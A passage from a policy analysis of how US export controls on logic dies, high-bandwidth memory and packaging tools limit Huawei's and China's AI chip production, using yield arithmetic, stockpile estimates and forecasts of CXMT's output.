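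At half TSMC's density, SMIC needs twice the area for the same number of transistors, and its higher defect rate means it needs even more wafer area per working chip. For example, if TSMC has 0.1 defects per cm², 45% of its 800 mm² dies work. SMIC could match the transistor count of one such die with four 400 mm² dies. If 35% of those work, SMIC would use about two and a half times as much wafer area for each set of four working dies as TSMC uses for one working die. The four dies would also use more power.

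SMIC can't do much about this without EUV machines. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* predicted that Huawei and SMIC would remain at 7 nm, "or perhaps a flawed 5 nm", for many years. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser, while TSMC moves to a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and keeps roughly a twofold lead in density through 2030.

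Low transistor density could eventually bring back the wafer shortage. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028. If performance rises in proportion to the number of transistors, and density rises by 20%, each 970 will need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950. At the yields above, a million 970s would take nearly 15,000 wafers a month, compared with about 4,400 for a million 950s. Better design could reduce that number, and SMIC's yields should improve, but Epoch AI also thinks the limit could move from memory back to SMIC's wafers if Huawei puts more logic in each chip.

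### How a stockpile delays a control

A control on something a buyer can store doesn't reduce the buyer's output until the stock runs out. If the buyer has S dies in stock, uses u a month and can get p a month from its own suppliers, the stock lasts

$$T = \frac{S}{u-p}\ \text{months}$$

At the 2025 rate of production, and with a quarter of packages failing, Huawei used about 160,000 dies a month. A stock of 2.9 million would have lasted 18 months with no domestic supply, and 36 months if SMIC had supplied half the dies. If SMIC's output reached 160,000 a month before the stock ran out, Huawei would not have to cut production.

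This seems to be roughly what happened. The stock covered much of Huawei's needs in 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still struggling with its 7 nm process. By the time the stock was running low, SMIC could make enough dies for the chips Huawei had memory for. The foundry controls therefore probably did little to reduce the number of chips Huawei could make after 2024, although they would have reduced it greatly without the diversion.

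The stored TSMC dies do go out of date, however, because they fit only the 910B and 910C, not the 950 or anything later. The stock gave Huawei time to increase SMIC's production, but not access to TSMC's newer processes. Huawei can't use those unless another diversion succeeds, so the foundry rule still matters even though China now makes its own 7 nm dies in large numbers.

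## The ban on high-bandwidth memory

The American ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes closer than any other control on China's AI chips to targeting the supply stage that limits production. HBM is now the main limit on how many advanced chips Huawei can make, because the ban made it scarce. It probably wasn't the main limit when the United States announced the ban in December 2024, since Chinese firms were buying Korean HBM in huge volumes while new logic dies were hard to get.

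### What the rule covers

American rules in 2022 and 2023 restricted AI processors but left China largely free to buy the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used alongside them, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* points out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but HBM sellers had until 31 December to comply.

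The rule defines HBM by its memory bandwidth density, which is the data a stack can move each second divided by the stack's area. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s per mm²) needs a licence. For a stack of 110 mm², an assumed but typical size, the threshold is 220 GB/s. The stacks in Nvidia's Blackwell chips deliver about 1,000 GB/s each, or roughly 9 GB/s per mm². BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks.

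The licence requirement applies to shipments to China, Macau and about two dozen other countries, including Russia and Iran. It also applies to Chinese companies abroad, so a Huawei subsidiary in Vietnam can't buy HBM there. By default, officials refuse licences for sales to these buyers and approve them for sales to the Chinese plants of firms headquartered elsewhere. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM with American tools, so the foreign direct product rule covers them as well as Micron.

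There are two main exceptions. The HBM rule doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because BIS controls those products through its performance thresholds for AI chips. China can therefore get HBM legally inside a licensed chip such as Nvidia's H200. The rule also lets American and some allied suppliers ship stacks below 3.3 GB/s per mm² without a licence, on conditions:

- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, with no distributor involved.
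- The supplier must ship it straight to the packaging site.
- The finished chip must generally stay below the AI chip thresholds.
- If the packaging site belongs to a firm from outside the United States and certain allied countries, it must send the finished chips back to the supplier, who counts the stacks in them. A discrepancy of more than 1% stops further shipments until the supplier resolves it.

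The rule uses 3.3 only as the ceiling for this exception, although CSIS gives it as the threshold for the countrywide ban. In practice, the exception covers non-AI uses of HBM2, a generation from 2016.

### Thirteen million stacks

The US government signalled for nine months that a ban was coming, and in that time Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. Epoch AI uses the same total of 13 million and estimates what happened to Huawei's share.

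| Huawei's stockpile | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| 80% of the 13 million | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four each | −1.2 |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight each | −4.9 |
| Lost because a fifth of packages failed | −1.5 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining HBM is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises that to 430,000, assuming that some of the 2025 chips used HBM that arrived after the ban, and expects the stock to run out during 2026. The 80% share is an assumption, so the date could be off by some months.

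The 7 million stacks bought during the four-week grace period are enough, after packaging losses, for about 700,000 910Cs, nearly as many as all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. In 2020, BIS avoided this problem by letting TSMC finish Huawei's wafers but take no new orders. A similar clause for HBM would have kept the transition period and prevented most of the last-minute buying.

The stock is also becoming outdated. Most of it is HBM2E in 16 GB stacks, which suit the 910C but not the Ascend 950DT, whose smaller version needs four 24 GB stacks. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that restricted HBM has kept reaching China since the ban, but at several times the usual price.

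### Why HBM is hard to make

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. Memory makers call successive generations of smaller cells 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ. According to Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, CXMT was making 1z DRAM in late 2025, while the three leading firms were shipping 1γ. DRAM at 1z is good enough for high-bandwidth memory up to HBM3. Smaller cells need finer printing and deeper, narrower holes for the capacitors, perhaps 60 times as deep as they are wide.

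The vertical connections between layers, called through-silicon vias, are 3–5 microns across and up to 100 microns deep. To thin the wafer without breaking it, the maker glues it to a stiff carrier and grinds it to about 50 microns, thinner than a human hair. Dies this thin warp and crack easily.

SK Hynix joins all the layers of a stack in one heating step and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron press the layers together one at a time with a film between them. SK Hynix's method is faster and removes heat better, but warping is harder to control. NAMICS, a Japanese company, supplies the compound only to SK Hynix. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method and will probably need years of work with a Chinese supplier to get good yields. Others are less sure which method CXMT uses.

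Every die in a stack has to work, and so does every joint. If 35% of dies were good and the maker stacked them untested, only one eight-high stack in about 4,400 would work (0.35⁸). Memory makers therefore test the dies on the wafer and stack only the ones that pass. The share of dies that end up in a working stack is then

$$\text{overall yield} = \text{die yield} \times (\text{yield per layer})^{\text{number of layers}}$$

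Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of dies for CXMT's eight-high HBM3 pass and 70% of stacks survive, for an overall yield of about 25%. A 70% stacking yield over eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. If that rate held for taller stacks, the results would be as follows.

| Layers | Stacks that work | Overall yield |
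|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 25% |
| 12 | 59% | 21% |
| 16 | 49% | 17% |

The yield of memory stacks would probably fall as they get taller, because taller stacks need thinner dies and trap more heat. Each failure also costs more, since a bad twelve-high stack wastes twelve dies that had passed their tests.

Most of CXMT's potential yield gain is in the DRAM fab, although Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle. By their figures, CXMT loses 65 of every 100 dies before stacking and only about 10 during it. If its die yield rose to the 85–90% they consider normal for mature 1z DRAM, overall yield would reach about 60% with no improvement in stacking. CXMT may never reach that die yield on 1z, however, because HBM dies are larger and more demanding than ordinary ones.

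### Which of the tools are under control

The December 2024 rule added several HBM tools to the control list. The table draws on that rule, Epoch AI's survey of stacking tools, and Zakaria's account of Chinese suppliers.

| Step | US control | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the DRAM | EUV and newer immersion machines barred; some older immersion machines allowed | A domestic immersion machine is on trial |
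| Etching and coating the capacitors | Licence needed for fabs that make advanced DRAM | Covers about 15% of China's needs for advanced etching and 5–10% for deposition |
| Etching the vias | Controlled, but Tokyo Electron's machines are not covered | AMEC and Naura sell suitable machines |
| Filling the vias | Controlled | Partial |
| Thinning the wafers | Few restrictions, except on the etching that exposes the vias | Japanese firms lead |
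| Cutting, aligning and bonding | None | Mostly foreign, though Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026 |

The via control covers machines that can etch a hole at least ten times as deep as it is wide, such as 5 microns wide and 50 deep, with less than 2% variation and at more than 7 microns a minute. AMEC advertises a machine that well exceeds that depth-to-width ratio. Its speed and reliability in daily use are less certain, but Zakaria doesn't expect vias to hold CXMT back.

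The controls are strictest on printing, where CXMT already owns many imported machines, and there are none on bonding. Export controls also can't restrict the trial and error that raises yields. Much of CXMT's know-how came from people. The company was founded in 2016 with designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and says it obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired a German engineer who had led DRAM development at Qimonda, Chinese engineers returning from American firms, and dozens of Koreans. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Bucy's task force would have considered this kind of transfer the most important.

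### CXMT's progress to December 2026

In February 2026 CXMT was making HBM2, comparable to what Korean firms first produced in 2016. By June it was working on HBM3 but having trouble keeping supply stable even for eight-high stacks. Wang and colleagues thought it might skip commercial HBM3 and go to HBM3E. At the end of August, The Information reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities (*China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). The Standard added that CXMT planned to expand in 2027, and that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and another designer, Cambricon, were testing the memory (*China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*).

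On 28 October, Reuters' sources said that 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and that limited production would start within two months. The earlier small quantities were probably samples for customers. In tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and one source expected it to cost more than comparable foreign products. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees the decision to go ahead as a sign of how short of memory China is. Another sign is that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose. In late November, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without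 saying who made it.

CXMT has not published a plan for HBM, and its share prospectus doesn't mention the product. The usual figures for its HBM production are forecasts by Wang and colleagues, given in wafer starts per month.

| | HBM | All CXMT DRAM | HBM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| End of 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| End of 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
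| End of 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

If HBM dies are 110 mm² each, about 580 fit on a wafer, enough for 72 eight-high stacks. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would get 18 usable stacks per wafer, while a firm with SK Hynix's yield would get about 50. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would therefore produce around 6.5 million stacks in a full year. That is close to AI Frontiers' guess of 7 million for 2026. AI Frontiers gives its figure in "dies", but its arithmetic works only for stacks.

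Epoch AI expects far fewer, with just under 1 million domestic stacks in Huawei's chips this year. It assumes that CXMT will reach a rate of 30,000 only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Those two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by a factor of four. The lower estimate fits the reports from October and November much better, though it may still be too high if CXMT's production is only now starting.

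Forecasts for 2030 are even rougher. Some analysts expect China to have 1.4 million DRAM wafer starts a month by the end of that year, about four-fifths of what Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together should have at the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks CXMT's HBM capacity could grow tenfold from the end of 2026, to about 300,000 wafers a month, if its total capacity triples and HBM takes up more than 30% of it.

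Whether CXMT makes that switch depends partly on the world price of ordinary memory. HBM uses far more wafers than ordinary DRAM and currently earns CXMT a lower margin. CXMT's operating margin in the first quarter of 2026 was about 70%, nearly all of it from ordinary memory, so the worldwide shortage gives the company a reason to put off HBM. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang 2026) notes that the shortage also gives it the money to expand later. The forecasts above assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT towards HBM whatever the margins. This seems likely, since state funds will own well over 30% of the company even after its share listing.

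American restrictions on CXMT as a company are fairly light. The Pentagon put it on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). CXMT sued over the designation on 28 August, as AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports. That list mainly limits dealings with the Pentagon and doesn't stop toolmakers from selling to CXMT. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would stop such sales. BIS considered doing so, but by early 2026 it seemed to have shelved the idea during trade talks with China. AI Frontiers also attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China.

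### Doing without HBM

Huawei's other response is the Ascend 950PR, which does not use HBM. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT but slower memory. Offering both chips makes sense because running a language model involves two kinds of work.

In the prefill step, the chip processes all the words, or tokens, in the user's prompt at once, so it can fetch each part of the model from memory once and use it thousands of times. In the decode step, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the model again for each token. Prefill is therefore mostly limited by arithmetic speed, and decode by memory bandwidth.

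A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, stored in 100 GB, and runs on a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rated speed of the 950. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter.

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Time to fetch the model once | 0.06 s | 0.025 s |
| Arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt | 2 s | 2 s |
| Tokens written per second for one user | 16 | 40 |

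Slower memory hardly affects how fast a chip processes the prompt, because the arithmetic takes more than thirty times as long as fetching data from memory. But it makes the chip two and a half times slower at generating the answer. Real systems narrow the gap somewhat by serving many users with each fetch.

Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's specifications and a purported photograph that the chip uses memory similar to LPDDR, the type used in phones. The allies have little hope of denying China this kind of memory. The Chinese company CXMT makes LPDDR in volume, and its best version matches those of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in published speed, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

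This substitution weakens the ban considerably, since about half of this year's Ascends are likely to be 950PRs. But an AI company that buys 950PRs for prefill still needs chips with fast memory for decode, and those still need HBM. Huawei doesn't seem to regard slow memory as a lasting solution either. Its published plans to 2029 include no other chip with slow memory, and they call for 14.4 TB/s on the Ascend 970, nine times the 950PR's bandwidth. Zakaria mentions more radical alternatives, such as fast flash memory and chips that compute inside the memory, but none is close to adoption.

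### Tightening the ban, and the case that it buys only a few years

On Epoch AI's forecasts, the ban announced in 2024 may have its full effect on the number of chips for perhaps only two or three years. Because of the stockpile, it began to bind fully only in 2026, and Epoch expects the constraint to start shifting away from HBM by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei can escape the limit without closing that gap, because it needs only enough HBM for the logic dies that SMIC can make.

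The ban's effect on quality should last longer than its effect on quantity. Micron reached 1β DRAM without EUV machines, and Zakaria expects that CXMT can too, which would be enough for HBM4. CXMT's HBM4 would lose about 10% of its bandwidth, by Zakaria's estimate, if CXMT used a memory process to make the base die, the layer that connects the stack to the processor. Beyond HBM4, CXMT would need EUV for the DRAM and an advanced logic process for the base die, so Zakaria expects it to struggle from HBM4E onwards. By the time the HBM ban stops limiting how many chips China makes, the older ban on EUV machines will probably be what keeps China's memory behind.

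AI Frontiers argues that the United States can still lengthen the delay. It recommends that the Dutch stop servicing ASML's machines in China, that BIS add CXMT to the Entity List, and that new controls cover hybrid bonding, which joins layers copper to copper without solder and allows taller stacks. It also calls for rewards for whistleblowers and a 60% larger budget for BIS.

Of these, the Entity List could matter most in the next few years, if Japan cooperates. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT had stockpiled enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, so a cut-off now would start to hurt at about the time CXMT is supposed to be expanding fastest. But American firms can't enforce it alone, because Tokyo Electron could keep selling, and Japanese law gives the government less power than Washington has to single out a foreign buyer. As a last resort, BIS could withdraw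 Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rule, which is also an option in the MATCH Act.

Any ban on DRAM tools would also have limits. CXMT could reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month without a new lithography machine by converting 29% of the DRAM capacity it should have at the end of 2026. It would lose ordinary memory production and profits, and it would need more tools for vias and stacking, but China can make or freely import most of those. CXMT could also double its output without extra capacity by raising its yield from 25% to 50%. Ending the servicing of its existing machines would be harder to work around, because it would affect yield as well as capacity.

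A control on hybrid bonding would have little effect on current production, since SK Hynix and its rivals stack HBM without it. The control would matter later, for stacks of sixteen or more layers, if it took effect before China had bought the equipment it needs. AI Frontiers recommends giving almost no notice of future controls, even if some allies object. This control may already be late, because China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines for hybrid bonding of individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

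## Advanced packaging

Governments don't always gain most by controlling the scarcest stage of production. In 2023 and 2024 the scarcest stage in making AI chips was probably packaging, and TSMC did about 90% of the most advanced kind. But denying it to China would have achieved very little, because Chinese firms could already package roughly as many AI chips as they could get dies and HBM for. Packaging tools may become a better target around 2030, when Huawei plans to start stacking logic dies in its AI chips.

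### TSMC's shortage

SemiAnalysis lists CoWoS among the main constraints on AI computing in the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. TSMC responded by greatly expanding CoWoS production. Epoch AI uses the figures below for the years to 2025, and TrendForce reports the 2026 figure as an estimate by investors. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports the last figure as market talk.

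| | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 |

That is about a ninefold increase from the end of 2023 to 2026. Packaging is easier to expand than logic fabrication because an interposer is usually just wiring, with no transistors to print. Chen puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, whereas TSMC's next 3-nanometre fabs won't all be in production until 2028. Other companies can also do some of the packaging. TSMC's customers have used outside packagers such as ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon are adopting a competing process from Intel.

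Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. It infers that packaging and memory were the main limits that year. The 90% is weak evidence for this, since few other companies need CoWoS and AI chip designers would use most of it even in a glut. The 12% is more informative, because a designer short of logic wafers could try to outbid phone makers for them, while one short of packaging had no other large industry to take capacity from.

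By March 2026 SemiAnalysis was calling CoWoS "tight but easing". It added that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would sit idle. This helps explain why TSMC's managers can describe both wafers and packaging as short at once. He Jun, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said in August that the gap was narrowing and that he expected substrates to be the worst shortage after memory in the coming years, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply in September.

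### Why China didn't need CoWoS

A ban on packaging AI chips for China in 2023 would have stopped almost nothing. The October 2022 rule already kept foreign fabs from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so TSMC had few such chips to package.

Chinese firms could do advanced packaging themselves. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled and packaged chips for foreign companies for decades, which has given them experience and scale. YMTC, which makes flash memory, already uses solder-free hybrid bonding. Epoch AI regards packaging as a relative strength for China, and Patel and colleagues identified HBM as the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025.

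Huawei also needs much less packaging than Nvidia. A 2,500 mm² interposer is more than enough for the two large dies and eight HBM stacks of an Ascend 910C, and about 15 interposers of that size fit on a wafer. If each Ascend uses one and 80% of packages work, making 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 takes about 10,400 wafers a month. That is less than TSMC's capacity at the end of 2023, and it is probably an overestimate, since the Ascend 950 is smaller.

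China loses some chip output by packaging chips less reliably. In the formula for chip output, packaging yield multiplies whichever input is smallest, so a failed package wastes scarce HBM even when packaging capacity is plentiful. TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98% (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*), while Epoch AI assumes 80% for Huawei. At these yields, TSMC could make about 1.84 million Ascends from the parts Huawei needs to make 1.5 million.

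This disadvantage will probably grow. SMIC's process will improve only slightly by 2028, so Huawei has to get most of its planned fourfold gain in performance per chip from larger dies or more dies per package. If each part of a package fails independently, doubling the number of parts squares the yield. Huawei's yield would fall from 80% to 64%, and TSMC's from 98% to 96%. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts that HBM remains Huawei's limit through 2028, but acknowledges that packaging or logic could bind first.

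### Who makes the stacking tools

Manufacturers do hybrid bonding in two ways. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer aligns and fuses two whole wafers, then cuts them into dies. In die-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer cuts up one wafer, tests the dies, and places the good ones individually on the other wafer. Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking, who makes them and whether export controls cover them.

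| Step | Makers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vias through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly: Lam is, Tokyo Electron is not |
| Filling the vias with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Few restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic, KLA and others | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group, 3M and others | No |
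| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | EV Group | No |
| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The machines that polish surfaces before bonding are also uncontrolled.

B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, disagrees about die-to-wafer bonders. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes him as saying that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control them. Epoch AI is more likely to be right, since AI Frontiers also treats hybrid bonding as a gap that new controls should fill. Yang may have been thinking of sales to listed companies such as Huawei, which can require a licence even for tools that are otherwise uncontrolled.

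The division between controlled and uncontrolled tools is less clear-cut than Epoch AI suggests. It argues that the uncontrolled tools cover the two-layer stacks Huawei is making now, and that the controlled ones matter for better yields and for a third layer. But a teardown of Huawei's first two-layer phone chip found about 80,000 vias running through the lower die (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*), so Huawei's suppliers can already etch and fill vias in a commercial product, despite the controls on those steps.

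A ban on bonders would also involve governments that matter less at other stages. EV Group is Austrian, SUSS MicroTec is German and Camtek is Israeli. Besi is Dutch, but more firms are entering its market. *Hybrid bonding heats up as Canon and LG take on established players* (Raaijmakers, 2025) reported that Canon planned to launch a hybrid bonder in 2026 and LG in 2028. *Korea's hybrid-bonding push targets Besi* (Raaijmakers, March 2026) counted four competing Korean projects.

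### What Besi's sales show

Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half. Besi's total orders that quarter reached a record €250 million, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its unit orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled again in early 2026.

Chinese firms may be stocking up on hybrid bonders, but these figures are weak evidence of it. The Chinese share covers everything Besi sells, and the orders come from customers worldwide. About 80% of Besi's 2025 revenue came from die attach, the general business of fixing dies in place (Saroha, 2026, *Why the takeover interest in BESI reflects a broader transformation*). Besi had also complained of weak Chinese demand through 2024, so part of the rise could be an ordinary recovery.

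Besi may also be the wrong company to watch. According to TechSoda, Huawei has favoured wafer-to-wafer bonding, for which the leading supplier is EV Group, a private company that publishes no accounts. Epoch AI thinks EV Group's Chinese sales have probably risen too.

### Huawei's plan to stack logic

Huawei's main long-term answer to the lack of EUV machines is LogicFolding, which splits a chip's circuits between two or more stacked dies. This fits more transistors on a given area of the package and replaces some long wires across the chip with very short vertical ones. By 2031, Huawei wants two stacked layers of 5 nm-class logic to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. It also hopes to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can pass through the whole face of the die rather than only its edges.

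Huawei launched the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone in September 2026. A month later, IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reported that the chip has two dies of identical size, about 121 mm² each. This is consistent with wafer-to-wafer bonding, which needs dies of the same size so that they line up across the wafer.

Huawei says its LogicFolding design raised density from 155 million transistors per mm² to 238 million, but Huawei counts the transistors in both dies and the area of only one. The chip uses about twice as much silicon as its predecessor for roughly 50% more transistors, so LogicFolding does not get more transistors from each SMIC wafer. TechSoda cites SemiAnalysis's calculation that counting this way would give AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip, 460 million transistors per mm², more than Huawei's target for 2031.

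It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked. The lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits, as Downing (2026) notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. But Bùi points out that the major blocks span both dies, with most of a processor core's arithmetic circuits on top and its caches underneath. This design is harder than putting a separate memory die under a finished processor, but easier than stacking two layers of hot, busy logic.

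Heat is less of a problem in a phone chip, which draws perhaps 10 watts, than in an Ascend, which draws hundreds. Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, says the folded chip runs cooler than its flat predecessor (Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*). Huawei reports a 41% power saving and a 13% higher peak speed, but the chip can't achieve both at once, because the saving comes at a lower clock speed and voltage. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* finds little new in the idea and points to rising costs, heat and the limits of design software.

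Huawei plans three more generations of folded phone chips before it uses folding in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will stack logic made on a much denser process than Huawei's.

### Why large dies are hard to stack

A stack works only if both of its dies work. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work and compares them with 800 mm² AI dies made at the same defect rate. The table adds the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die and excludes bonding failures.

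| Die area | Dies that work | Stacks that work if nobody tests the dies first | Increase in working stacks from testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 1.4 times |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 2.8 times |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 8 times |

Real chips would do somewhat better, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest. But wafer-to-wafer bonding still joins good dies to bad ones at random, and the resulting waste is tolerable for phone chips but far too high for the largest AI dies. Die-to-wafer bonding avoids most of that waste by using only dies that have passed their tests. This matters for export controls because Huawei will probably need die-to-wafer bonders if it wants to stack large dies, even though it has concentrated on wafer-to-wafer bonding. Its alternatives are to stack smaller dies and put more stacks in each package, or to raise SMIC's yields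 a great deal.

### Whether to control bonding tools now

Some members of Congress want much broader tool controls. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report from the House Select Committee on the CCP, calls for restrictions across the whole chain of chip production. The MATCH Act would only partly cover bonding. It would ban at least immersion lithography and cryogenic etching machines countrywide, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office. Officials could add bonders, but only if China doesn't make comparable ones in high volume.

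The act would also cut off all fabs run by Huawei, SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Hua Hong from a much wider range of equipment, which should include bonders. The packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are not on that list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the bill as introduced, does not name them as needing comprehensive controls either. Unless officials added their plants, one of these companies could buy bonders and do the bonding for Huawei.

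The best argument for acting soon is that Huawei will spend the next few years learning to bond phone chips. If the allies wait until the Ascend 990 is nearly ready, Chinese firms will already own the bonding machines and know how to run them, as happened with immersion lithography.

But a ban would reduce China's AI computing only if Chinese bonders were still inadequate for large dies in 2030. Naura and Piotech already supply bonding tools, and Hwatsing makes polishing machines, though little public evidence exists on how well these work in mass production. A bonder seems far easier to develop than an EUV machine, given how many Japanese and Korean firms expect to enter the market within a few years. China will more likely than not have its own usable bonders by 2030, though getting good yields on large dies could take longer.

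A ban would also give Naura and Piotech the customers they need to improve. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that sweeping legislation against Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers could provoke retaliation and speed up China's replacement of foreign tools. A ban by the United States alone would mostly hurt Applied Materials and leave Besi free to sell. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, reported in October 2026 that Applied Materials would raise its stake in Besi to about 20%, but a minority stake doesn't put Besi's exports under American law.

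A ban on all bonding tools therefore doesn't seem worthwhile. A narrower control on die-to-wafer bonders and inspection tools makes more sense, provided the Dutch join and buyers get little notice. Controlling inspection tools may be the more useful part, because two of the three main makers are American and finding defects helps raise packaging yields, which are low enough that Huawei already loses finished chips. Even the narrower control would probably do less in the next few years than ending the servicing of China's immersion lithography machines.

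## How much AI compute the controls cost China

A control reduces China's compute by the amount China would have had without that control, minus the amount it actually has. Nobody can observe what China would have had, so estimates rely on models of what Chinese firms would otherwise have made, bought or rented. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. In 2026 the HBM ban probably reduces China's domestic production by at least several hundred thousand H100e. The ban on buying Nvidia's best chips probably reduces China's compute by several million H100e.

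### Production, imports and rentals

Chinese firms can use chips made in China (D), import finished chips legally or illegally (M), or rent compute abroad (R). If the subscript 0 means "without the control" and 1 means "with it", then

$$\text{forgone compute} = (D_0 + M_0 + R_0) - (D_1 + M_1 + R_1)$$

A ban on HBM or fab tools mainly reduces D. A ban on finished chips reduces M but can raise the other two, because firms rent abroad what they can't import and Huawei gains customers. More customers don't help Huawei much now, because it can't fill its existing orders. It has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But the extra sales help pay for later expansion.

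The amounts of compute lost to separate controls can't be added up. Suppose a country could import enough parts for 1 million chips a month, and can itself make enough logic dies for 300,000 and enough HBM for 60,000.

| Controls in force | Chips per month |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| Logic dies only | 300,000 |
| HBM only | 60,000 |
| Both | 60,000 |

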